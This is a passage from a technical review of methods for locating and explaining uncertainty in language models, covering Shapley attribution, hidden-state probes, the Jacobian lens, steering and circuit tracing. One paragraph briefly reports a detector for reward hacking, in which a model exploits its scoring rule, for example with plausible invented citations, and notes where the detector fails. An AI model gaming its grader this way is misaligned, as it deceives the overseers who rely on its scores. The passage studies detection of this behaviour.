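The sum runs over every set A of phrases that leaves out phrase k, and n is the number of phrases. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the phrases in which exactly the phrases in A come before k. The shares add up to the total fall in entropy.

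Suppose that clarifying either of two phrases alone lowers the entropy by 0.09 nats, and clarifying both lowers it by 0.59. If phrase 1 is clarified first, it gets credit for 0.09 and phrase 2 gets the remaining 0.50. If phrase 2 is clarified first, the numbers are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each phrase (0.09 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.295 nats.

The equal split hides the fact that most of the effect comes from the combination. Of the 0.59 nats, 0.41 disappear only when the user clarifies both phrases. Two quite different questions would produce the same Shapley values:

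| How the phrases interact | Fall from phrase 1 alone | Fall from phrase 2 alone | Fall from both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They mostly work together | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.295 |
| They work independently | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.59 | 0.295 |
| Either one settles the matter | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.295 |

If the user answers only one follow-up question, the entropy could fall by 0.09, 0.295 or 0.59 nats, and the Shapley values do not show which. Leave-one-out, a simpler rule, credits each phrase with the fall in entropy when the user clarifies it last. In these three cases, it gives each phrase 0.50, 0.295 and 0 nats, respectively. These values distinguish the cases, but they add up to the total fall only when the phrases work independently.

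### Finding the ambiguous phrase

Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, apply this formula to prompts. In one of their examples, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he went there to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or the side of a river. Their method, ShaQ, has four steps:

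1. A language model picks out the ambiguous phrases.
2. A language model writes three premises for each phrase, each of which fixes one meaning.
3. The model under study answers the question five times under every combination of premises, and another model groups all the answers by meaning.
4. For each set of phrases, the program averages the answers over the premises of the phrases outside the set and computes the entropy. It then applies the Shapley formula.

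Because the last step reuses the same answers, clarifying another phrase can never appear to raise the expected entropy. With separate samples for each set, it could appear to do so by chance.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the total ambiguity was higher for questions that annotators had marked as ambiguous. They used the search queries from AmbigQA and 150 sentence pairs from AmbiEnt, where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither.

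| AUROC for detecting ambiguity | AmbigQA, GPT-4 | AmbiEnt, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| ShaQ, total | 0.658 | 0.777 |
| ShaQ, largest share | 0.642 | 0.778 |
| Clarification ensembling | 0.607 | 0.554 |
| Ensemble of prompts with different worked examples | 0.603 | 0.590 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.572 | 0.576 |
| Leave-one-out, total | 0.504 | 0.490 |

ShaQ's gain on AmbiEnt is large, but its gain on AmbigQA depends on the model. When GPT-5.4 mini gave and grouped the answers, clarification ensembling scored 0.646 and ShaQ 0.636. The comparison also provides little evidence about the Shapley values themselves, because any other rule that divided the same total without remainder would have the same AUROC in the top row. ShaQ's advantage over clarification ensembling must therefore come from how it finds phrases and writes clarifications. The largest share does depend on how the total is divided,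 but it detects ambiguity about as well as the total does.

Neither dataset marks which phrases are ambiguous, so Lee and colleagues tested ShaQ's phrase-level scores indirectly. They gave a language model the uncertainty scores for an ambiguous question and told it to rewrite the question as a user might. With ShaQ's scores, entropy fell from 0.375 to 0.337 and the model changed 5.5 words on average. With a single semantic entropy score, entropy fell to 0.342 and the model changed 6.5 words. Judging by the reported averages, the test appears to have used only about 33 questions, so the difference in entropy is too small to mean much. A fairer comparison would give the model the same list of ambiguous phrases without the Shapley values, because the list alone might explain why it made fewer edits.

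Lee and colleagues also ran the method on staged interviews between doctors and patients. In one, it flagged the patient's statement that their phlegm was "pretty dark", and the doctor next asked whether there was blood in it. This example shows what phrase-level scores could do, but the researchers chose a few cases and did not measure how often the flags were right.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of phrases. Two phrases with three premises each have 9 combinations and need 45 answers, while five phrases have 243 combinations and need 1,215. The main AmbigQA experiments took about 20,200 requests to the models, and the AmbiEnt experiments took about 17,800. Lee and colleagues reduce the total computation by reusing the computation for the shared question and by using smaller models.

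### Earlier work on tables and images

Watson and colleagues had already replaced the prediction with entropy in the Shapley formula, mostly for models that take a fixed list of inputs. In one experiment, they added a little noise to a single input in the test data of four datasets. That input then received large positive or negative shares, as it should. They also scored the words of film reviews for a model that classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable. In one uncertain case, the model's uncertainty seemed to come from "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained".

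Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, divide the variance of an ensemble's predictions among pairs of inputs. They first explain each model's prediction in the ordinary way and then compute how these explanations vary together across the ensemble:

share of the pair (i, j) = Cov(e(i), e(j))

Here e(i) is the contribution of input i to one model's prediction. Suppose e(1) and e(2) are both +1 in one model and both −1 in another. The models predict 2 and −2, so the variance is 4. Each input accounts for 1 on its own, and the interaction between them accounts for the remaining 2. If the contributions are instead +1 and −1 in one model and −1 and +1 in the other, both models predict 0 and the variance is zero. Each input still accounts for 1, but the interaction accounts for −2. A table of pairs therefore shows joint effects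 that are lost when each input is given a single number.

Bley and colleagues tested the method by removing inputs in order of their shares and tracking how quickly the uncertainty fell. Across seven datasets, the average area under the curve of remaining uncertainty was 0.269 for their best version and 0.303 for sampled Shapley values, where lower is better. The best version ignored interactions between inputs, whereas a version that split each interaction equally between its two inputs scored 0.284. The researchers suggest that interactions are hard to assign to single inputs and become unreliable as more inputs are removed.

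Attribution has since become the main approach to explaining uncertainty, according to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which reviews ways of evaluating attributions. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) extends the entropy version to models with several outputs. The tests on tables and images have a clear advantage over those on language models because the experimenters created the source of uncertainty themselves and could check whether the method found it.

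### When the fact is missing

Uncertainty caused by a missing fact can't be traced to a word in the prompt. For the question about the drug sotorasib, all 0.69 nats of uncertainty remain after clarification, and the method of Lee and colleagues does not assign them to any phrase. This is the right result for a measure of ambiguity, but the user still doesn't know why the model is uncertain.

A method that divides the total entropy among words by replacing them would give a misleading explanation. If replacing "sotorasib" with the name of a familiar drug makes the model certain, the method attributes the whole 0.69 to "sotorasib". The same can happen when "Gimme Shelter" is replaced with a song that only one person has sung, or "fair coin" with "two-headed coin". In all three cases, the method would highlight the name or object that the question is about. But the user can clarify only the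 question about the song. The question about the drug calls for a search, and nothing will settle the coin toss in advance.

Using smaller units of the input does not solve the problem. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) computes an entropy at each position in the prompt that measures how many other tokens could plausibly appear there given the rest of the text. Many drug names would fit in place of "sotorasib", so the entropy there could be high whether or not the model knows the drug's target.

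The best evidence that attribution can still help with missing knowledge comes from an experiment on image classifiers. Bley and colleagues trained five networks to classify faces as male or female, using training data from which they had removed every picture with eyeglasses. When the networks were shown faces with glasses, the method attributed much of their uncertainty to the glasses. Further training on the missing pictures reduced the share attributed to glasses. The researchers examined the 100 images on which this training had lowered uncertainty most, so the experiment shows that the method can find a gap in the training data, but not how reliably.

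An attribution can therefore point to the part of the input that requires the missing knowledge. For a language model, this could help choose what to search for, such as "sotorasib". But the map of the glasses alone did not show that the cause was a lack of training data. Bley and colleagues knew the cause because they had removed the pictures from the training data, and they confirmed it by putting them back.

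### Choices that change the shares

An attribution always compares the input with an alternative, called a baseline. For a sentence, the baseline could be the same sentence with a word deleted, masked or replaced, and each choice can change the result. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that researchers justify the Shapley value as the only rule with certain desirable properties, yet apply it in many ways that give very different answers. Some versions give credit to inputs that the model does not use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that the explanations rank the inputs in the same order.

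The definition of the payoff matters just as much. In the singer example, clarification ensembling averages the predictions for the two readings and then takes the entropy, so it attributes 0.37 of the 0.69 nats to the choice of reading. A method that takes the entropy for each reading and then averages gets 0.33 nats both before and after clarification, so it attributes none of the uncertainty to the choice of reading. Lee and colleagues use the entropy of the average. Watson and colleagues define both versions but use the average of the entropies in their experiments.

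Researchers must also choose the units, which can be tokens, words, phrases, or features inside the model, as in attribution graphs. In the worked example, suppose phrase 2 consists of two words that have an effect only when the user clarifies both. If each word counts as a separate player, the share of phrase 1 falls from 0.295 to 0.227, although neither the question nor the model has changed. Sometimes the problem is something the user left out, so there is no unit to choose. In one such case, Lee and colleagues highlight the place where the user could add the missing information.

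For long answers, it is also unclear which uncertainty to divide among the parts of the input. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) describes a model that began part of a mathematical solution with the word "At", to which it had given a probability of only 0.252. This probably reflected uncertainty about the wording rather than the reasoning, so dividing the entropy at that point among the words of the prompt would explain a choice of style. Grouping answers by meaning avoids this problem when answers are short. But a long answer may contain one claim that is uncertain because the question was ambiguous and another that is uncertain because the model lacks a fact, and a single entropy for the whole answer combines the two.

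### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some common uses of attribution can be no better than guessing. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP, the standard Shapley method for predictions. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if each input's share depends only on that input's own effect whenever the model adds up separate effects of its inputs.

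Suppose someone uses an input's share to judge whether raising that input would raise or lower the output. Let sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed chances of a correct judgement in the two cases. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin and ignoring the share already reaches 1. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the input but have the same share. This is possible because the share also depends on how the model behaves far from the input, near the baseline. So a share of zero does not show that the output is insensitive to the input.

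The theorem requires a rich class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks, and inputs that can take many values. It concerns the worst case, so real networks could be easier to explain. But when Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based only on small changes to the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

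In a related result, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. This is a realistic concern for language models because words in a prompt often carry overlapping information.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues limit the scope of such results in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025). They call an explanation informative if it rules out some ways the model might behave on other inputs. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative if the depth has a known limit. An explanation can therefore be useful when the user already knows the model is simple. Günther and colleagues prove this only for tabular data, and a large language model is unlikely to count as simple. They accept that uninformative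 explanations may do little harm in exploratory work, where researchers test the resulting ideas.

These theorems do not apply directly to the Shapley method for prompts, because each phrase has only three premises and the user wants to know the effect of clarifying a phrase, not of changing it slightly. Still, clarifying one phrase can reduce uncertainty much more than clarifying another with an equal share, so the shares alone are a poor guide to which phrase to clarify.

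Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly, even if this takes many queries. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms. For ambiguous prompts, the method of Lee and colleagues already computes the fall in entropy for every set of phrases before averaging these figures into shares. A system deciding what to ask could use the figures directly. In the worked example, asking about one phrase would remove 0.09 nats of entropy, and asking about both would remove 0.59.

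## Reading kinds of uncertainty from hidden states

Clarifying a question phrase by phrase can take more than a thousand answers. A model computes its hidden states anyway, so if they record what kind of uncertainty it has, a program could read this in a single pass with almost no extra computation. This might work even when the answers don't reveal a problem, such as when a model always interprets an incomplete question the same way.

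Two results support this idea. Simple probes on a small model can predict which of the small model's uncertainties a much larger model would resolve. The difference between the hidden states for ambiguous questions and those for clarified versions also translates into words such as "ambiguous".

### Predicting what a larger model knows

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, use the Swedish lake Vänern to illustrate two kinds of uncertainty. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is uncertain there lacks a fact. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, so even a model with complete knowledge of lakes could not predict the next word with certainty.

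Sorting ordinary text in this way requires the true probabilities of the next token, which nobody has, so the researchers used a much larger model as a substitute. Larger models trained with more computation predict text better and should have fewer gaps in their knowledge. If the small model is uncertain about a token and the large one is almost certain, the token was knowable and the small model's uncertainty counts as epistemic. If both are uncertain, the researchers call the uncertainty "aleatoric-like" rather than aleatoric, because the large model may lack the same fact.

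By this definition, the target of the drug sotorasib is knowable if the larger model has learned it. The coin and the singer on "Gimme Shelter" would probably get the same label as each other, because the larger model would still split its probability between two answers in each case.

Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes on the small model's middle layers to predict the large model's confidence. They used Wikipedia articles written after the LLaMA models' training data ended, so the large model could not have memorised them. The two models' entropies usually rise and fall together, so a probe could succeed just by reading the small model's entropy. To prevent this, they kept only tokens where that entropy fell in a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits (1.39 to 2.08 nats). They also balanced the two classes and matched them on the immediately preceding tokens.

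| AUROC of a linear probe trained on Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, predicting 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B, predicting 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B, predicting 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

On Wikipedia, the small model's entropy alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54 for both LLaMA pairs, while the probes were right 85% to 86% of the time. The probes also worked on computer code and parliamentary debates, so they had learned more than patterns specific to Wikipedia text. But this was an easy version of the task, which included only tokens where the large model's entropy was either near zero or as high as the small model's. With the other tokens included, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell to about 75%.

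The probes may also have learned something simpler, which is to recognise when the next token belongs to a specific fact. The tokens that only the large model could predict were typically dates, names and technical terms. Because the experimenters had already selected tokens on which the small model was uncertain, a probe could do well just by recognising such contexts. This would still be useful for deciding when to search, but the probe would be detecting a property of the text rather than the model's ignorance.

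Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs no larger model. They took one of the small model's guesses, placed it in the prompt as if it came from another document, and checked whether the model copied it. The model should copy the guess if it is uncertain because it lacks a fact, but not if it is uncertain because many continuations are possible. The test separated these two cases with an AUROC of 0.71 for LLaMA 7B and 30B, but only 0.53 to 0.54 for the Pythia models.

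*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists this work alongside findings that hidden states can reveal the type of an error, or show that a question is unanswerable before the model refuses. It overstates the work's result by saying that hidden states separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty without labels. The accurate probes needed labels from a larger model, and the version without labels measured copying instead of reading hidden states.

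### The Jacobian lens

A probe finds only the property someone trained it to find. The Jacobian lens instead translates a hidden state into words from the model's vocabulary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to find concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize", meaning that it could readily put them into words if the occasion arose.

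A small change to a hidden state h at layer ℓ and token t alters the final-layer states at that token and every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. Since it differs from one context to another, the researchers average it over token positions and a thousand prompts:

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t

To read a hidden state, the lens skips the remaining layers and uses this average instead:

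lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here norm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final state into logits. The result is a ranked list of words that the hidden state tends to make the model produce, now or later.

The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular context. Suppose a small change in some direction raises the logit of "river" by 0.3 in one context and lowers it by 0.3 in another. The average is zero, so the lens does not associate that direction with "river". If the same change raises the logit of "unclear" by 0.2 in both contexts, the average is 0.2, so the lens associates the direction with "unclear".

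When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the output. The lens can thus detect concepts that the model represents but does not output. But it reads only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features lie outside the part of the hidden state that the lens reads, and the model can still write fluently when researchers suppress the part it does read. The lens would miss a cause of uncertainty that acts only through the features outside that part.

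### From word lists to four kinds of uncertainty

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues use the lens in reverse, starting with words for different kinds of uncertainty and finding the directions in the hidden state that make the model more likely to output them.

| Category | Some uncertainty words | Some certainty words |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | ambiguous, puzzling, unclear | clarifying, doubtless, unchanging |
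| Incompleteness | undetermined, unexplained, unknown | complete, determined, undisputed |
| Conflicting evidence | inconclusive, contradictory, inconsistent | conclusive, substantiated, unambiguously |
| General uncertainty | dubious, doubtful, improbable | affirming, emphatic, resolute |

The method has five steps:

1. Take 61 uncertainty words and 348 certainty words from published lists. A separate language model sorts them into the four categories by comparing each word with a one-line definition of each category. Words that take more than one token drop out.
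2. Multiply each word's row of W by the averaged Jacobian. This gives the direction in the hidden state that promotes that word.
3. For each category, average the directions of the uncertainty words and subtract the average for the certainty words. The subtraction removes what the two groups have in common.
4. Adjust the four resulting directions so that they are at right angles to one another.
5. Project the hidden state of each token onto the four directions and turn the results into positive scores.

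If a(c) is the projection onto category c, after rescaling the four projections to a combined length of 1, the score and the share are

s(c) = ln(1 + exp(2a(c))), share(c) = s(c) / Σ s

None of this requires examples of right and wrong answers. Once someone has computed the averaged Jacobian for a model, the readout adds less than a millisecond per answer.

In the paper's main example, Qwen3.5 answers "Was Hamlet left-handed, and did he love Ophelia?" by saying that Shakespeare never specifies which hand Hamlet used, and that Hamlet did love Ophelia but cruelly rejected her. The readout leans towards incompleteness where the answer describes what Shakespeare left out, towards ambiguity at the word "play", and then towards conflicting evidence where the answer contrasts Hamlet's love with his cruelty. It ends on general uncertainty at the final "her".

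The first and third readings fit the text well. But the model could be certain that Shakespeare never mentions Hamlet's handedness, so the readout may reflect the subject of the sentence rather than any doubt about it. There is also no obvious reason for general uncertainty at "her".

### What the shares leave out

The shares always add up to one, even when the model is certain. If the rescaled projections are all 0.5, the hidden state points towards uncertainty in every category, and each score is 1.31 and each share is 25%. If they are all −0.5, the state points towards certainty in every category, and each score falls to 0.31, but each share is still 25%.

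Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the shares do not show how much uncertainty is present, and suggest looking at the separate scores as well. The scores do distinguish the two cases above, but they also lose information, because the projections are rescaled first. When the projections on all other categories are zero, a projection of 0.2 on ambiguity gives the same scores as one of 0.02. In both cases, ambiguity gets a 51% share and each other category gets 16%. No share can exceed about 60% under this formula, so even in the clearest case the other categories get about 40% between them.

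The choice of categories also limits what the method can find. None of the four covers chance, so the coin toss has no category of its own. The "incompleteness" category covers any missing information, whether the user left it out of the question or the model never learned it. A perfect readout could therefore apply the same label to the drug question, which calls for a search, and to a question that only the user can complete.

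### Testing the category labels

Liang and colleagues note that uncertainty has no ground truth, so researchers have to evaluate an uncertainty score against something else, usually whether the answer was correct. The source of uncertainty is easier to check, because an experimenter can create it by leaving out a number or making a pronoun ambiguous.

Braun and colleagues created sources in this way, using twelve pairs of prompts for each category. In one pair, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64. In the ambiguous version, "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity, and in the other version, the morning van was. The prompts avoid words like "ambiguous" and "uncertain". The researchers averaged the differences between the paired hidden states and used the lens to translate the result into words.

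The results for Qwen3.5 are the best evidence that a model represents these kinds of uncertainty differently. Out of 248,320 tokens, "ambiguous" ranked second and "ambiguity" fifth for the ambiguous prompts. For prompts with conflicting evidence, "controversial" ranked second and "contentious" fourth. English prompts with a missing number produced words for inability in several languages, including Chinese and Russian. Random directions produced no meaningful words.

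However, the categories are only partly distinct. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Between ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, so the three directions had much in common. One of the prompts for general uncertainty mentions a kitten whose tag lists its weight as 9 kilograms, and the top words were "dubious" and "suspicious". These words suggest that the model represented the claim as implausible, which is different from being unsure of its answer.

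This experiment compared averages over twelve pairs, and the paper does not report how often the readout gives the right category for a single prompt. Someone could measure this by applying the readout to the 48 existing uncertain prompts and counting how often the highest score matches the intended category. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The incomplete prompts lack information that the user should have supplied, so the experiment does not cover facts that the model never learned.

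The paper's other examples do not fill this gap. For each category, the researchers wrote one prompt and showed the readout for one answer, with the highest 10% of readings highlighted. This rule highlights something in every answer, however certain the model is. The example for general uncertainty asks for the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 8. The model correctly worked out that no such triangle exists, which leaves little to be uncertain about.

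A better test would resemble Braun and colleagues' experiment on emotions. They built directions for anger, sadness and fear in the same way and compared them with human labels on 5,427 Reddit comments, obtaining AUROCs of 0.75, 0.77 and 0.80. Among the 1,262 comments that people had labelled as negative, the sadness direction still identified the sad ones with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.43 for a direction for negative feeling in general. This method can therefore separate related categories, at least for emotions.

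They also tried it on reward hacking, where a model exploits the rule that scores its answer without doing the task properly. This time they took the words from the model by decoding the difference between cheating and honest answers. The AUROC on new examples was above 0.9 for all three models. However, the words included "joke", "fake" and "bizarre", and the method did worst on cheats that looked like normal text, such as plausible invented citations. The method had learned to detect answers that seemed absurd. A direction for ambiguity could have a similar weakness and respond to any text that discusses several possibilities.

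The lens reads which words a model is inclined to output, which may not reflect the cause of its uncertainty. A model that lacks a fact might be inclined to call the question unclear, much as the models tested by Baan and colleagues attributed their factual inconsistencies to ambiguities that did not exist. The readout would then show ambiguity, which would match the model's likely explanation but not the actual cause. The inclination towards uncertainty words is also usually weak. At the end of the model's reasoning, an uncertainty word was among the lens's top 15 words in at most 0.1% of cases, so *U-Space* mostly measures a slight shift towards words that are still far down the list.

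### Steering each direction

If a direction only described the text, adding it to the hidden states should not make the model doubtful. Braun and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5 by adding one category direction u(c) at a time:

h′ = h + λ‖h‖u(c)

The dose λ is a fraction of the hidden state's length, and the examples use doses from 0.03 to 0.17 at each of layers 32 to 54 of the model's 64. Some examples change only the hidden states of the prompt and then let the model answer normally. Another adds the ambiguity direction to 50 tokens in the middle of the model's reasoning.

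Steering along these directions could make the model hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions, and the ambiguity direction made it doubt the passage where the steering was applied. This shows that the directions affect behaviour, but the evidence consists of individual examples, so it doesn't establish that each direction produces its own kind of doubt. To establish that, the experimenters would have to steer the model along each direction on many questions and count the responses. The ambiguity direction should make the model ask what the user meant, the incompleteness direction should make it say that something is missing, and random directions of the same length should do neither.

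### Creating noise in the worked examples

In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) test their method by changing the source of uncertainty in controlled steps. In in-context learning, the model infers a task from several solved examples in the prompt. The researchers count uncertainty as aleatoric when it results from wrong labels on some of the examples, which make the data itself unreliable, and as epistemic when the examples are correctly labeled but the final question has an unfamiliar form.

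Their method uses attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Earlier researchers found that the combined output of certain heads, called a function vector, represents the task the model has inferred. Chung and colleagues select the 20 heads that contribute most to the right answer and add up their outputs for the current prompt. They then add this vector to the hidden state a third of the way through the model and compute the entropy of the new prediction. Since the vector is supposed to remove uncertainty about the task, they count the remaining entropy as aleatoric and the entropy that the vector removed as epistemic.

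This follows the standard formula with the task in place of the model's parameters, but the formula averages over many possible tasks, while the method normally uses one vector. As a result, the epistemic part can be negative if adding the vector makes the prediction less certain. The method also changes the computation rather than only reading the hidden states.

Using multiple-choice questions about word meanings, Chung and colleagues flipped an increasing share of the example labels and measured the rank correlation between that share and the aleatoric score. In a second test, they left the labels alone and distorted the final question by rephrasing it and inserting special characters. A good aleatoric score should rise as more labels are flipped and stay the same when the question is distorted.

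| Rank correlation | Flipped labels: total entropy | Flipped labels: aleatoric score | Distorted question: total entropy | Distorted question: aleatoric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.177 | 0.167 | 0.213 | 0.148 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.385 | 0.424 | 0.115 | 0.076 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.734 | 0.798 | 0.081 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.737 | 0.751 | 0.295 | 0.289 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.546 | 0.657 | −0.039 | −0.021 |

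The aleatoric score is better than total entropy in nine of the ten comparisons, but usually only slightly. For Qwen2.5 7B, the two scores are almost the same, so the method hardly separated the two kinds of uncertainty. The second test is also weak for LLaMA 2 70B and Mistral 7B, because distorting the question barely changed even the total entropy. The method looks most promising on the largest model, although that model's aleatoric score tracked flipped labels less well than its total entropy on a set of news articles (0.731 compared with 0.767).

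### Feature gaps when the answer is in a passage

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, study a model that answers questions about a passage in its prompt. They compare its prediction P with the prediction P* of an ideal model that has no gaps in its knowledge or abilities:

total uncertainty = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P)

The first term, which they call aleatoric, is the entropy of the ideal model. The second, which they call epistemic, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions match and grows as they differ more.

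In the running examples, the ideal model is certain that sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, so a real model that splits its probability evenly between two answers has 0 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.69 nats of epistemic uncertainty. On the coin toss, both models split evenly, so all 0.69 nats are aleatoric. Comparing with an ideal model avoids a fault of ensembles, which classify a gap in knowledge as aleatoric uncertainty when every member shares it. The singer example still gets the same result as the coin toss if the ideal model also splits evenly between the two performances.

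Nobody has the ideal model, so Bakman and colleagues substitute the real model given the best possible general instructions. This is reasonable for questions about a passage, because the passage contains the facts. It would work badly for the drug question asked without a passage. General instructions cannot supply a fact the model never learned, so the substitute would be just as uncertain as the model without them, and the uncertainty from the missing fact would again count as aleatoric.

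They then prove that the epistemic term cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between the two models' final hidden states. To estimate this distance, they assume that three features account for most of it:

- **Context reliance** is whether the model uses the passage instead of its memory. The researchers find its direction by comparing hidden states under the instructions "look at the context" and "use your own knowledge".
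- **Context comprehension** is whether the model has found the relevant information. Here they compare hidden states with and without the correct answer added to the passage.
- **Honesty** is whether the model avoids deliberately giving a false answer, and they find it with the instructions "be honest" and "be a liar".

Bakman and colleagues use 256 labelled answers to choose the best layer for each of three features and learn how to weight the features. Computing a score then takes only three multiplications of a hidden state by a stored direction. They used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well the score predicted errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, their method reached 0.666, and the best competing method reached 0.535. For Mistral 7B on questions about long stories, it reached only 0.385, compared with 0.544 for semantic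 entropy. They attribute this weaker result to stories that were too long for the model.

These features could be more useful than the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic", because they suggest what to fix. If context reliance is low, one could tell the model to use the passage, and if comprehension is low, one could highlight the relevant part. But the experiments tested only whether the features predict wrong answers. On questions about scientific papers, the best single predictor was honesty for Llama and Qwen and context reliance for Mistral. Bakman and colleagues attribute such variation to randomness from the small number of labelled examples, so the strongest feature does not reliably show what went wrong. One could test the context reliance feature directly by giving the model passages that contradict what it learned in training and checking whether the feature is low when the model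 answers from memory.

### Following uncertainty through reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering produce hundreds or thousands of tokens, and their uncertainty can change along the way. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured this uncertainty at every token for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used output probabilities and gradients rather than hidden states, so their work shows what token-by-token measurements can reveal without the labels of *U-Space*.

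They use the entropy of the next token as one measure of aleatoric uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, they calculate how strongly a probability would respond to small changes in the model's parameters θ:

epistemic uncertainty ≈ ‖∇p(y | text so far, θ)‖²

If tiny changes would alter the probability a lot, training has not firmly determined it. The researchers compute this for both the next token and the model's final answer, which takes an extra forward and backward pass at each step.

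Incorrect reasoning generally had higher entropy and higher epistemic uncertainty about the next token than correct reasoning, but its epistemic uncertainty about the final answer was lower. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret this as a model taking poorly supported steps towards a wrong answer that resembles its training data. If they are right, the two kinds of uncertainty can move in opposite directions, and a single score would hide this. They caution that their estimates depend on approximations that nobody can strictly verify.

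The average level and trend of these measures predicted whether the final answer was correct. On school mathematics, the AUROC reached 0.807, or 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens. On logic puzzles, it ranged from 0.519 to 0.799 across the five models and was close to chance for two of them.

One of their examples is an ambiguous question about how much more likely one outcome of a die roll is than another. The model correctly found probabilities of 50% and 25%, and its reasoning included both the difference, 25 percentage points, and the ratio, 200%. The expected answer was 25%, but in one run the model chose the ratio. Its uncertainty at that point rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. The largest peaks, however, were at the start of the reasoning and at the heading before the final answer, and the researchers think these came from the way the text splits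 into tokens. The measurements showed where the model made its choice, but a person had to read the text to recognise that the question had two meanings.

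## Tracing and changing the computation behind uncertainty

Grünefeld and colleagues could measure the rise in a model's uncertainty when it wavered between two readings of a question about dice, but they could not identify what in the network produced that rise. Probes have a related limitation, because they may detect a type of question rather than the model's ignorance.

Changing the computation is a more direct test. If a component produces the model's uncertainty, turning it down should make the model answer questions it otherwise wouldn't, and turning it up should make the model express uncertainty about questions it normally answers. Changing unrelated components by the same amount should have neither effect. A component that is only correlated with uncertainty will fail these tests, even if a probe can accurately predict uncertainty from it. A causal explanation is also more useful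 to developers because it identifies the step where a different signal would have changed the response.

### A circuit for declining to answer

The best-known causal account of a model's doubt concerns questions about people. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the company Anthropic, in four steps:

1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million features, many of which people can label.
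2. For a single prompt, they computed how strongly each active feature affected the others and the next token. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose links are causal effects.
3. They removed the weak links and grouped features with related meanings by hand.
4. They boosted or inhibited these groups in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

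The last step matters because the graph describes the imitation, which reproduces the original only approximately and takes its attention patterns as given.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and writes that it can find no record of such a sports figure. In the graph for this reply, features that respond to any prompt in chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features. A general feature for first names activates a group of features for unfamiliar names, which strengthens the "can't answer" group. The model therefore declines by default. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

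Most of the interventions supported this account:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Boost "known answer" | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
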